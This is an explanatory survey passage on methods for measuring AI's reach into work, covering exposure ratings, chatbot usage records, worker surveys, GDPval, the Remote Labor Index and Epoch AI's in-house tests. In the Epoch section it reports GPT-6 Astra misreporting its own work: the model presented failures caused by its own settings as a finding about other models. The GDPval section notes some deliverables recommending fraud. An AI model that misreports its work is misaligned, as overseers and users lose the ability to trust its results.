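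Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* also reports the objection that the method is circular, because the technology under study serves as the measuring instrument. The critics recommend that researchers report results from several models, which would at least show readers how much the results depend on the rater. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) found marked differences among projections built by different methods and averaged five of them, including their own. An average cancels errors that point in different directions, but if every rater overestimates how much AI helps with a task such as legal research, the average will be too high as well.

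### Matching conversations to work

Records of use avoid the guesswork about what AI might help with, but each conversation still has to be matched to a type of work. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, written for the first edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues used a classifier to assign each of more than four million Claude conversations to a single O\*NET task. Anthropic reported that about 36% of occupations had some AI use for at least a quarter of their tasks, and about 4% for at least three quarters. A year later, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. This figure seems to be a running total across reports, so it cannot fall. An occupation can also reach the one-quarter mark when only a small minority of its workers use Claude, because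 the measure counts tasks rather than people.

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft studied 200,000 American conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from the first nine months of 2024. They separated the user's goal from the AI's action. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train others to use equipment. In 40% of conversations, the goal and the action had no work activity in common. A study that recorded only the goal would count the AI as operating a printer when it had only explained how to.

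They also matched conversations to work activities instead of task statements. O\*NET groups its detailed work activities into 332 broader "intermediate work activities", and a language model picked every one that fitted a conversation. If it picked several, each got an equal share of the conversation.

Whether chats are matched to tasks or to activities changes which occupations seem to use AI. O\*NET has separate programming tasks for data scientists, web developers, database architects and 30 other occupations, but a single intermediate activity for all of them. Suppose a thousand people ask a chatbot to fix code. The chats seldom reveal the person's occupation, so a classifier that must choose one task has little basis for its choice. If it tends to pick the database architects' task, they will seem to use AI heavily while data scientists seem not to use it. If it matches the chats to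 activities instead, all 33 occupations are counted as using AI, including any whose members never used the chatbot. Matching to tasks can therefore make AI use look too concentrated, and matching to activities can make it look too widespread. Massenkoff and McCrory later reduced the false concentration in Anthropic's data by dividing the count between tasks with very similar wording.

Tomlinson and colleagues combined their records into an "applicability score" for each occupation. For the users' goals, the score of occupation $i$ is

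$$\text{score}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, k_j\, c_j\, s_j$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is activity $j$'s share of the occupation, based on O\*NET's ratings of relevance and importance. The term $k_j$ is 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use, and 0 otherwise. The term $c_j$ is the fraction of conversations involving activity $j$ in which a language model judged that Copilot had completed the user's task. The term $s_j$ is the fraction in which it judged that Copilot could help with at least a moderate part of the activity, which keeps a question about what a mitochondrion is from counting as biological research. A similar sum covers the AI's actions, and the final score is the average of the two sums.

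The researchers chose the 0.05% cut-off so that as few occupations as possible would have all or none of their activities covered. This is sensible for ranking occupations, but it isn't based on what AI can do. When they tried cut-offs from 0.001% to 1%, the ranking hardly changed, but the share of workers with a given part of their work covered changed a lot. They conclude that usage data alone cannot support claims about how many workers have, for example, at least a quarter of their tasks affected. If they are right, Anthropic's 36% and 49% figures are also less reliable than they appear.

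Their scores correlate with the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues at 0.73 across occupations, where 1 would be a perfect match. This moderately supports the ratings, although both methods apply judgements about text to the same O\*NET lists and could share some mistakes.

### Theoretical coverage and actual use

In March 2026 Massenkoff and McCrory put the 2023 ratings and Anthropic's usage records into one chart. The gap between them attracted a good deal of attention. These are the values for four groups of occupations, as Yanatma (2026) gives them in *How AI will reshape work*, an article for Euronews:

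| Occupational group | Theoretical coverage | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 94% | 36% |
| Business and finance | 94% | 28% |
| Office and administrative support | 90% | 34% |
| Architecture and engineering | 85% | about 4% |

(The text of Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, the web edition of the report, has 33% for computer and mathematical work, slightly below the 35.8% in Yanatma's article.)

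The 94% in the table's first row is the share of computing work for which raters in 2023 thought a language model could halve the time. It is not the share AI can do, and the 36% is not the share people let it do. Massenkoff and McCrory label the 94% figure β, but E2 tasks probably get full credit in it, as they do in ζ. If E2 tasks got half credit, an average of 94% would require at least 88% of the work to be E1, and GPT-4 gave that label to only 14% of tasks overall.

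The 36% is more complicated. Steele and Cruz spell out the formula. A task gets zero if the 2023 ratings called it unexposed or if it accounts for less than 0.0025% of Claude's traffic, about 100 queries. Any other task gets

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{automated share}$$

where the automated share is the part of its use in which people hand the task over instead of working on it together with Claude. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks, weighted by estimates of the time each one takes, and average the occupations by employment.

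Under this formula, part of the gap would remain no matter how widely people used Claude. If people used it for every feasible computing task but always stayed involved, observed exposure would be 47%, half of the theoretical figure. An observed exposure of 36% means that tasks with regular Claude use take up between 36% and 72% of working time in computing occupations. For business and finance, the range is 28% to 57%. A task can count toward these ranges even if few people use Claude for it.

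The records also come from one company's products. An engineer who uses another developer's model, or AI built into design software, doesn't appear in them, which may explain some of the 4% for architecture and engineering. Massenkoff and McCrory mention legal constraints, special software and the need for human checks as other reasons for low use. The 2023 ratings list "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it. They still think the rating is correct, because a language model could in theory speed the work up.

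The ratings fit well with the tasks people use Claude for. Tasks rated E1 account for 68% of use, though they make up only about one in seven of O\*NET's tasks, and tasks rated E0 account for 3%. So the raters rarely overlooked a task that people later used Claude for. Records of use can't show whether the raters were right about the drug refills and the many other exposed tasks with little or no use.

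### Asking the workers

Chat logs leave out people who don't use AI, so they can't show what fraction of workers use it. To find out, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers aged 18 to 64 online. They pooled four waves from August 2025 to May 2026, with 13,920 workers. Respondents typed in their job title, and the researchers matched it to an occupation. Each person then saw the ten detailed work activities that O\*NET's ratings suggest are most important in that occupation, ticked the ones they did in their job (4.7 on average), and marked those for which they regularly used generative AI.

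An activity's adoption rate is the share of people doing it who use AI for it. The rate was highest, at 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and was zero for ten activities, including collecting biological specimens from patients. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI in their jobs.

The survey can show how well the 2023 ratings predict who uses AI. The table shows how much of the variation in adoption each total explains, where 100% would mean perfect prediction.

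| Total | Between occupations | Between activities |
|---|---|---|
| α | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| β | 40% | 34% |
| ζ | 50% | 44% |

The most generous total predicts best, as would be expected if developers have since built much of the software that the E2 ratings assumed. This is another reason not to treat α as a cautious estimate of what AI can help with today.

Half of the variation between occupations remains unexplained, and some predictions are far off. The rating ζ predicts that 54% of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI, but 7.6% do. Bick and colleagues suggest that fixed procedures, limited technical skills and rules about confidential data keep adoption low in clerical work. They also found that 61% of construction equipment operators use it, compared with a predicted 20%, though the 61% figure is hard to interpret.

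The published figures include occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. The occupations with the biggest misses will tend to be those where chance affected the figures most.

Whether a worker uses AI for an activity depends more on the worker than on the activity. The activity alone explains about 11% of the variation, while the activity and the worker together explain 44%. For example, about half of the people who research laws, precedents or other legal data use AI for it, and the other half could presumably get much the same products. The fact that someone doesn't use AI for a task is therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't help with it.

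#### Why chat logs look different

Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with usage records from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, after converting all of the data to the 332 intermediate work activities. The survey's correlation with the chat records is low, at 0.34 for Anthropic, 0.11 for OpenAI and 0.10 for Microsoft. The correlation between Anthropic's and Microsoft's records is only 0.08, so the choice between tasks and activities cannot fully explain why their results differ. These two sets of records match much better on the ranking of activities (a correlation of 0.62) than on each activity's share of use, because a few activities dominate each company's records. The largest is designing computer systems for Anthropic, at 17% of use, and gathering information for Microsoft, at 23%.

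Bick and colleagues favour the explanation that classifiers assign too many chats to activities with generic names. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15% of OpenAI's messages, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists it. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report or a contract, and O\*NET includes the editing in that task. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a paper, the work belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise." A classifier given only the chat will probably choose data analysis, which isn't on O\*NET's list for economics professors. A researcher who then uses O\*NET's lists to infer which occupations the chats came from will count the professor's chat towards a different occupation.

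This convincingly explains why the sources disagree, but the survey's figure for editing, 0.1% of AI use, is surely too low as a description of what people do with chatbots. Respondents saw only ten activities from their own occupation's list, so a lawyer who uses AI mainly to edit had no way to say so. Bick and colleagues themselves suggest that chat records may fit a list of basic activities better than they fit O\*NET's list.

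Even perfectly classified chats would not show what share of the people who do a task use AI for it. A task's share of chats depends on how many people do it, how many of them use AI, and how many chats each use takes. Suppose 10% of workers do task A and half of them use AI for it, while 50% do task B and a tenth of them use AI. If each use takes one chat, both tasks produce the same number of chats, although adoption is five times higher for A. If each use of A takes four chats instead, A accounts for 80% of the two tasks' chats.

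### One task under five measures

Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to draft a will without AI and 75 minutes with a chatbot. The 75 minutes include finding and correcting errors, since every chatbot draft contains at least one. Of the lawyers who draft wills, 30% work this way, always going back and forth with the AI. Suppose also that a language model reads these chats and judges 80% of them complete and 60% at least moderately helpful for the activity as a whole.

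| Measure | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rating | E1, full credit | A possible time saving of at least half |
| Survey of workers | 30% | Use |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | 0.5 | Neither; it helps to rank occupations |
| Microsoft's applicability score | 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6) | Neither; it helps to rank occupations |
| Trial in which the will must be ready to sign | 0% | Whether the AI completes the task |

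A plain count of chats, like the survey, would be evidence of use. The two composite scores combine use with cut-offs and judgements, so a score of 0.5 does not represent half of anything in the lawyer's working day. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's estimate that AI could do 40.2% of work, measured by working time, also comes from ratings, so it isn't evidence of completed tasks either.

Microsoft's measure comes closest to checking the work, since it includes a judgement of whether the AI completed what the user asked for. Tomlinson and colleagues found that these judgements largely match users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for different activities. Anthropic (2026) similarly has Claude estimate its own success from transcripts. But a transcript usually ends before anyone relies on the result. A user can approve a will with an invalid clause, and the model reading the chat may miss it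 too. A lawyer may also ask the AI for only part of the task and do the rest outside the chat.

If the next version of the chatbot drafted wills without errors, the trial result would go from 0% to 100%. The exposure rating would still be E1, and the survey would still show 30% until more lawyers tried it.

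## Turning a listed task into a test

The O\*NET activity "Prepare legal documents" is too general to give to an AI and grade the result. To test an AI on it, someone has to write a task instance, a concrete piece of work with inputs and a required result that stands for the listed task. For example, the instance might ask for a will for a client in Ohio who has two children and a house, and include a folder of the client's emails and a note that the will should be ready to sign.

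The instance adds the specifics that O\*NET leaves out, so another lawyer can check the result for mistakes. But it covers only a small part of the original task, which also includes much harder wills and every other kind of legal document. Somebody has also done part of the lawyer's job before the test starts, by finding out that the client wants a will, collecting the papers and deciding what the draft should contain.

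The wording of the request determines how much of this preparation the AI has to do itself.

| What the AI receives | What it has to do besides drafting |
|---|---|
| All the facts, an outline of the clauses and the required format | Nothing |
| The required format, and facts scattered over twelve files | Find the facts that matter |
| "Please draft the client's will," and access to the firm's files | Work out what the firm's wills look like and which facts are missing |
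| A question about repairing the house, and files that include a will leaving it to a brother who has died | Notice that the client needs a new will |

A results table could list any of these as a test of preparing legal documents, although an AI that can do the first might fail the other three.

### GDPval: professionals write the request

To build OpenAI's test *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year.

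To decide which occupations were mostly digital, they had a language model label each of an occupation's O\*NET tasks as digital or not. They weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency, and included the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight. This rule excludes an occupation at 59%, even though most of its work is digital. The $3 trillion includes all the pay of each included occupation, although up to 40% of its work goes untested because the test tasks must be digital.

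Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the tasks, based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable made by a professional, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. The published scores come from a "gold" subset of 220, five per occupation.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that a GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average. In their summary statistics for the full set, the mean is 8.6 hours, but a few very long tasks (the longest took 605 hours) pull it up. The median is four hours, so a typical task is half a day's work.

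The tasks went through an average of five human reviews. One reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided. This makes the test fair, since nobody fails because they lack a fact that only the task's writer knew. It also excludes work that depends on such facts, which is a good part of the work in many offices. Software also screened the submissions and flagged any that looked too simple, such as tasks that would take five minutes.

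The share of listed work that these tasks represent depends on which level of O\*NET is counted. The gold subset touches 26 of O\*NET's 41 broad work activities (63%), but only 208 of the 1,470 task statements for the occupations (14%). With five gold tasks, most of the 22 statements for lawyers would go untested unless each task covered several. Many tasks do, but a request that involves both interpreting a regulation and drafting a contract gets one verdict for both.

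Professionals from the relevant occupation graded the work. In the 2025 results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Suppose an occupation has the minimum 60% share of digital work needed to qualify, weighted by O\*NET's ratings. If the 47.6% rate held for all its digital tasks, the AI would match or beat a professional on about 29% of the occupation's work (0.6 × 47.6%).

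The 47.6% is also out of date. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, and GDPval scores have probably risen too.

### Taking the context away

A GDPval request contains the full context of the task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to figure out the context and what to work on, and they ran an experiment to see how much this matters.

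They shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem, and details of what the result should look like. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, did worse on them and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the published ones.

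This removal was mild because the reference files were still attached. The AI only had to search a folder for information that an employee might have to look for across a company. The lower scores may also not be entirely due to the AI's weakness. Some formatting preferences are impossible to guess, and a professional given only the short request might also have got them wrong.

The effect of context can be written as a weighted average. Let $c$ be the chance that the AI finds the context it needs, $p_1$ its success rate when it has that context, and $p_0$ its success rate when it doesn't. Its success rate on the task as it arrives in real life is then

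$$p = c\,p_1 + (1-c)\,p_0$$

Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time when it has the full context and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and it finds the context in 60% of cases. Its overall success rate is then 52% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1). A test that supplies all the context in the prompt measures only the 80% rate.

The figure an employer should care about depends on who can supply the context and how much work that takes. If a job takes a professional eight hours and writing a complete request takes two, even a perfect AI saves at most six hours. When the context is already in a standard form, as with many insurance claims, supplying it takes almost no work, so the 80% figure is the right one.

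The professionals who graded the work in GDPval rated 89% of the requests as well specified, meaning that they matched real-world expectations of clarity, and only about 3% as overspecified. An attorney among the experts said that the legal tasks had ambiguous facts, as in practice. This is fair evidence that the requests are not artificially easy. But a real request can be short and still clear, because the colleague who receives it remembers earlier jobs for the same client. GDPval's writers had to put that context into the prompt or choose tasks that didn't need it.

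GDPval leaves out work that needs extensive unwritten knowledge, personal data, a company's own software, or communication with other people. The AI gets one request and returns one result, so the test doesn't cover revising work after a client reads the first draft and changes their mind.

### The Remote Labor Index: work that clients had already bought

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) took its tasks from the freelance market instead of a list of occupations. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI hired freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. They collected 550 projects this way, added some from other sources, and kept 240 after checking. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the finished work, and the time and price the freelancer reported.

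Mazeika and colleagues sorted the projects by Upwork's 64 categories rather than by O\*NET. Even O\*NET's detailed work activities include entries as general as "Retrieve information from electronic sources," and knowing that a test covers one of these tells readers little about which kinds of remote work it includes. The final set of projects covers 23 of the Upwork categories.

The projects are larger than GDPval's tasks, with a mean of 28.9 hours of human work and a median of 11.5. They also involve much more design, video, audio and 3D modelling. In one, a client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colours of gold. Another requires a 60-second animated advertisement that "builds trust in the brand" for a tree-care firm. The only input file is a recording of the voiceover, so the AI has to decide what appears on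 the screen.

The commissions are real, but the briefs were edited somewhat. Freelancers supplied them after completing the work, and the researchers asked for clarifications or missing files where necessary. In some projects, the researchers left features of the finished work out of the brief, and evaluators had instructions to ignore those features. A freelancer who is unsure whether the client wants a round or a pointed prong can ask, but the AI was told "Do not ask any questions."

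The index also leaves out work that requires a team, client contact or physical presence, and work whose quality can only be judged later, such as improving a website's position in search results. Most legal categories are missing because the files would contain personal information, so the index provides little evidence about the task "Prepare legal documents."

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced work at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. GPT-5 did so on 1.7%, but its win rate on GDPval was 39%, so the choice of tasks and standard changed its result by a factor of more than 20. The kind of work probably matters more than the length of the project, since later results from the Center for AI Safety show no tendency for AI to fail more often on the longer projects within the index. Agents did well on some audio, image, report-writing and data-visualization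 projects, and badly where they had to look at or listen to their own work to find faults. Evaluators found 46% of the deliverables to be of poor quality, 36% incomplete and 18% corrupted, and some had several of these faults.

#### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The testers also gave the agents much better test conditions between the two rounds. The October budget in the table comes from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public ranking.

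| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Time limit | One hour by default for agents using a desktop | 24 hours |
| Software | A command line or a Linux desktop, with tools for generating images, speech and video | A Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor where needed |
| Checking before delivery | By the agent itself, if at all | By a second agent acting as a demanding client |

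The last row may be the most important. In the first round, agents spent an average of $2.34 per project and none reached the $30 limit, so a higher limit alone would have changed little. In July, the second agent opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved results and allowed extra spending to produce better work.

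The ranking lists no older model with the July set-up, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from better models. Earlier results show that the set-up can matter a good deal. In the first round, GPT-5 completed four projects with one set of tools and two with another. On GDPval, a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points. The three July models are easier to compare with each other because they worked under similar conditions, but Fable 5 had three times the budget of the others. The Center gave it more because it costs more per word, and most of its projects would otherwise have hit the limit.

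Using the best available set-up is still reasonable for measuring what AI can do now, since a company that wants an advertisement made will also use this year's tools. Measuring how fast the models themselves are improving would require running an old model with the new tools.

The 16.1% that The Decoder reported for Fable 5 was an earlier figure from the same round. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6%. The later 15.8% is consistent with three successes among those 22. No newer round appears to have come out by early December 2026, although Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

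Outsiders can inspect only ten of the projects. The other 230 are private, which keeps them out of models' training data but makes it hard to check how representative they are. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* has the label "Not enough info" instead of a verdict.

### Epoch AI: an employer tests its own work

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has tried the most direct approach by giving AI the work its own employees do. It began with *How close is AI to taking my job*, for which researcher Anson Ho picked tasks from his job and had AI agents attempt them, but the agents failed them all.

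The institute extended the idea to other employees' work in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each attempted every task once, with their own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and no help from people.

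*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to the AI. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The share of tasks done was therefore zero, even though the average score was 65%.

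The failures show what a new employee is expected to pick up without being told. The designers gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics, and it still produced a chart with too much information. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Nobody had asked it to check whether its own settings had caused the failures, but any research manager would expect it to.

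In November Epoch tested six models again, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees.

Eleven tasks from one small research institute are a poor basis for any claim about the economy. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks, and people who study the limits of AI may be inclined to pick ones that it fails in interesting ways. The advantage is that the people who set the standard also need the work. They can judge a report by whether they would publish it, without having to imagine, as a GDPval grader does, whether an employer would be happy with it.

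### Removing tasks that AI can already do

The October tests would have had at least one success if Epoch had kept a basic charting task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Removing such a task makes sense because people grade this work by hand, and a task that every leading model passes no longer helps to tell them apart. But removing it changes what the score means. With the chart as a twelfth task, Fable 5.1 would have done one task in 12, or 8%, instead of none. Its average score would have risen from 65% to about 68%, if every task counts equally and the chart gets full marks.

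The distortion grows if testers keep doing this. Suppose an employer lists 20 tasks, AI masters four of them each year, and the employer replaces each mastered task with one that AI can't yet do. After three years, AI can do 60% of the original list but 0% of the current one. A reader who follows only the published share will conclude that AI hasn't improved.

Mazeika and colleagues made a similar choice before they ran their test. They excluded content writing and related categories from the Remote Labor Index, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. They did not remove individual projects from other categories for that reason. Suppose the excluded writing would have made up 10% of the projects, and AI could do 80% of it in both rounds. Including it would have made the results about 10% in October and 22% in July, instead of 2.5% and 15.8%. AI's share would have roughly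 doubled instead of rising sixfold, so the exclusion would have made the level look too low and the growth too fast.

GDPval screens out tasks that look too simple, which probably also lowers its scores, though it is hard to say by how much. Five-minute jobs may take up a lot of an office worker's day. A test without them can still measure progress on difficult work well, but its score is not the share of the day AI could take over.

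Testers can fix this with little effort. Once AI has mastered a task, they can stop grading it but still count it as done, checking occasionally that newer models still pass. They can then publish one share for the original list and another for the tasks they still grade. For Epoch's chart, they would also need to decide whether succeeding "most of the time" counts as done, since that would meet a required success rate of 50% but perhaps not one of 95%.

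### Who specifies the work, and who notices what is missing

The three tests give different parts of the job to the people who set them up.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who specifies the task | A professional hired to write it | A client and a freelancer, with later editing by researchers | The employer that needs the work |
| Where the context is | In the request and attached files | In the brief and input files | In a workspace like a new employee's |
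| Can the AI ask a person? | No | No | No |
| Must it notice things nobody mentioned? | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |

The professionals hired to write GDPval's tasks had good reason to make their requests complete, because strangers would grade the results. An Upwork client who wants a ring designed may leave matters of taste to the freelancer. An employer can leave even more unsaid, because employees can look at earlier work. If missing context makes tasks harder, AI should do best on GDPval, and in 2025 it did score far higher there than on the Remote Labor Index. But the three tests also differ in subject, length and grading standard, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to context. Isolating the effect of context requires an experiment like OpenAI's, which used a longer and a shorter version of the same tasks.

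None of the tests lets the AI ask a person questions, which could bias the results in either direction. An AI that could have finished the ring project after asking a quick question about the prongs fails it instead. But the tests also don't measure whether an AI knows when to ask, and one that confidently guesses at a client's wishes may be worse in practice than its score suggests.

Noticing something nobody mentioned is the hardest part of a task to test. The Remote Labor Index tells the AI to produce only the deliverables described, so the AI has little reason to point out a problem outside the brief. A GDPval grader may prefer a report that flags an unexpected risk, but the AI can fulfill the request without flagging one.

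Surge AI built its tax benchmark to test whether an AI can find problems that the client didn't know to raise. Each assignment comes with about 36 files. In one example, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The tax break on up to $250,000 of profit usually requires the owner to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates qualify, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. She would need to know this if the sale fell through and selling took another year.

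The agent answered Anna's question correctly, so a test that graded only the answer would have passed it. Surge AI could mark the omission because someone there had thought of the deadline. A list of required points leaves out any problem its writer overlooked, and comparing the AI's work with a good professional's helps only if the professional spotted that problem.

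## Setting the pass mark and choosing who grades

A lawyer who gets a draft will from an AI might throw it away, spend twenty minutes correcting it, or send it straight to the client. Whether the AI has done the task depends on which of these outcomes counts as success. Tests of AI use at least six pass marks:

| Pass mark | What it requires of a draft will |
|---|---|
| Useful after editing | Correcting it takes less time than starting afresh |
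| Usable as delivered | The client could sign it as it is |
| As good as an average worker's | A typical lawyer would have written nothing better |
| As good as an expert's, or better | A grader likes it at least as much as one experienced lawyer's draft |
| Accepted by a client | Someone who had paid for a will would take it |
| Every rubric item met | It covers every point on a list written beforehand |

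The table is ordered only roughly from lenient to strict. A client may be happy with a will that an experienced lawyer would have drafted better. Graders may prefer a draft to that lawyer's even though it misses a point on the list.

### The same answers under four pass marks

In the MIT survey by Mertens and colleagues, evaluators scored each AI answer on a scale that contains several of these marks, which makes it easy to see the effect of moving the mark. GPT-4 first screened the tasks in O\*NET and kept the 63% on which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote instances of these tasks, each limited to about 150 words, with all the necessary information in the prompt and a text-only result. For each instance, five of 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

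The evaluators were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation. The researchers recruited them through the survey platform Prolific. The evaluators first confirmed that an instance was realistic and representative of the task, then rated the five answers from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see them. Nobody told them that AI models had written the answers. The July 2026 version has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 instances of 6,648 O\*NET tasks.

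| Pass mark | Score needed | Share of answers that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, if necessary after editing | 4 | At least 90% |
| Minimally sufficient without edits | 7 | 60% |
| Average worker's quality | 8 | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker's | 9 | 27% |

Mertens and colleagues don't present the first row as a result, but it follows from their summary statistics, where the tenth-percentile score is 4. They count answers that need editing as help for the worker, not automation. From the same answers and ratings, one could report that AI succeeds nine times out of ten or about one time in four.

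The 60% is an average over all 41 models, including small ones and some from 2023, so it understates what the best models could do even when the survey began. The survey included no models released in 2026. The evaluators saw no human answer, so they compared the AI's work with their own idea of an average worker. The top score means only that an answer is better than that imagined average, which is a lower standard than beating an expert.

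The share of answers that pass is sensitive to how strictly evaluators use the scale. If every evaluator had scored one point lower, 49.7% of answers would have been rated minimally sufficient instead of 60%.

### The projections for 2030

Mertens and colleagues also project that by 2030 leading models will succeed on such tasks 88% to 97% of the time at the minimally sufficient mark, 85% to 96% at average quality, and 78% to 91% at superior quality. The ranges reflect differences in task length, not uncertainty about the pace of progress.

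The projection assumes that the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, grow by a constant factor each year. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, leading models went from about 60% success in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The odds rose from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of 1.56 in 15 months. Continuing at that rate would bring them to about 11.5 in early 2030, or 92% success. Even at a constant rate of growth in the odds, the gains in percentage points get smaller as success approaches 100%.

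If the projections are right, the choice of pass mark will matter much less in 2030. The gap between the minimally sufficient and superior marks is 33 points in the pooled results and 6 to 10 points in the projections, partly because the pooled results cover all 41 models and the projections cover only the leading ones.

This is a long way to extend 15 months of data. Mertens and colleagues call the projections an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow and improvements in hardware and algorithms may become harder to find. Progress could also speed up, so the bound isn't strict. A bigger problem with quoting the 97% is that it refers to short written tasks with every relevant fact in the prompt. An AI could reach 97% on such tasks and still fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

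### Failures of different sizes

With a pass mark, an answer that needed one more example fails just as one that could injure somebody does. Patwardhan and colleagues studied how serious the failures were in GDPval, in which graders compare AI work with an expert's. They asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The reviewers rated about 29% of them as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, for instance because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the reviewers thought the AI's work was better than the human's. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker than the human's.

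GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. If the other 61% were all losses and the sample is typical, about 82% of its deliverables were usable, roughly twice the share that beat the expert, and nearly 2% were catastrophic. A firm that needs slides for an internal meeting might accept these figures, but a clinic could hardly accept the 2%. The catastrophic share can't be worked out from the win rate or the usable share.

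The lenient mark is worth most when checking is cheap. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the expected time $T$ for an expert who lets the AI try once and redoes the work if the result isn't good enough:

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here $M$ is the AI's working time, $R$ is the expert's reviewing time, $w$ is the AI's win rate, and $H$ is the time the expert needs without AI. On average, $R$ was 109 minutes for a first review and $H$ was 404 minutes. GPT-5 needed four or five minutes and reduces the expert's total time by only about 11%. The win rate has to be above about 28% for the expert to save any time, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, makes the expert slower.

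The formula underrates the AI in one respect, because an expert who gets an acceptable draft will usually improve it rather than start again. But it also overrates the AI by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the review misses, a limitation Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge.

### Partial credit

The best models met 65% of Epoch AI's criteria for its employees' work, but Epoch would still have rejected or returned every piece. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is 65% of the way to automating these tasks, because it may be meeting the easier criteria. For example, AI can suggest promising research directions but struggles to turn them into experiments someone could run.

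Suppose a report is graded on 20 criteria and an AI meets 13 of them (65%), including the ones on layout, sources and grammar. If one of the seven it misses is the choice of method, a person has to redo the analysis and rewrite most of the text, so the AI may have saved almost no time.

Other benchmarks show a similar gap between partial and complete success. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, which gives AI agents 101 assignments in a simulated software company. The requirements for each assignment are scattered among 26 simulated colleagues and sometimes conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the reported problem, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

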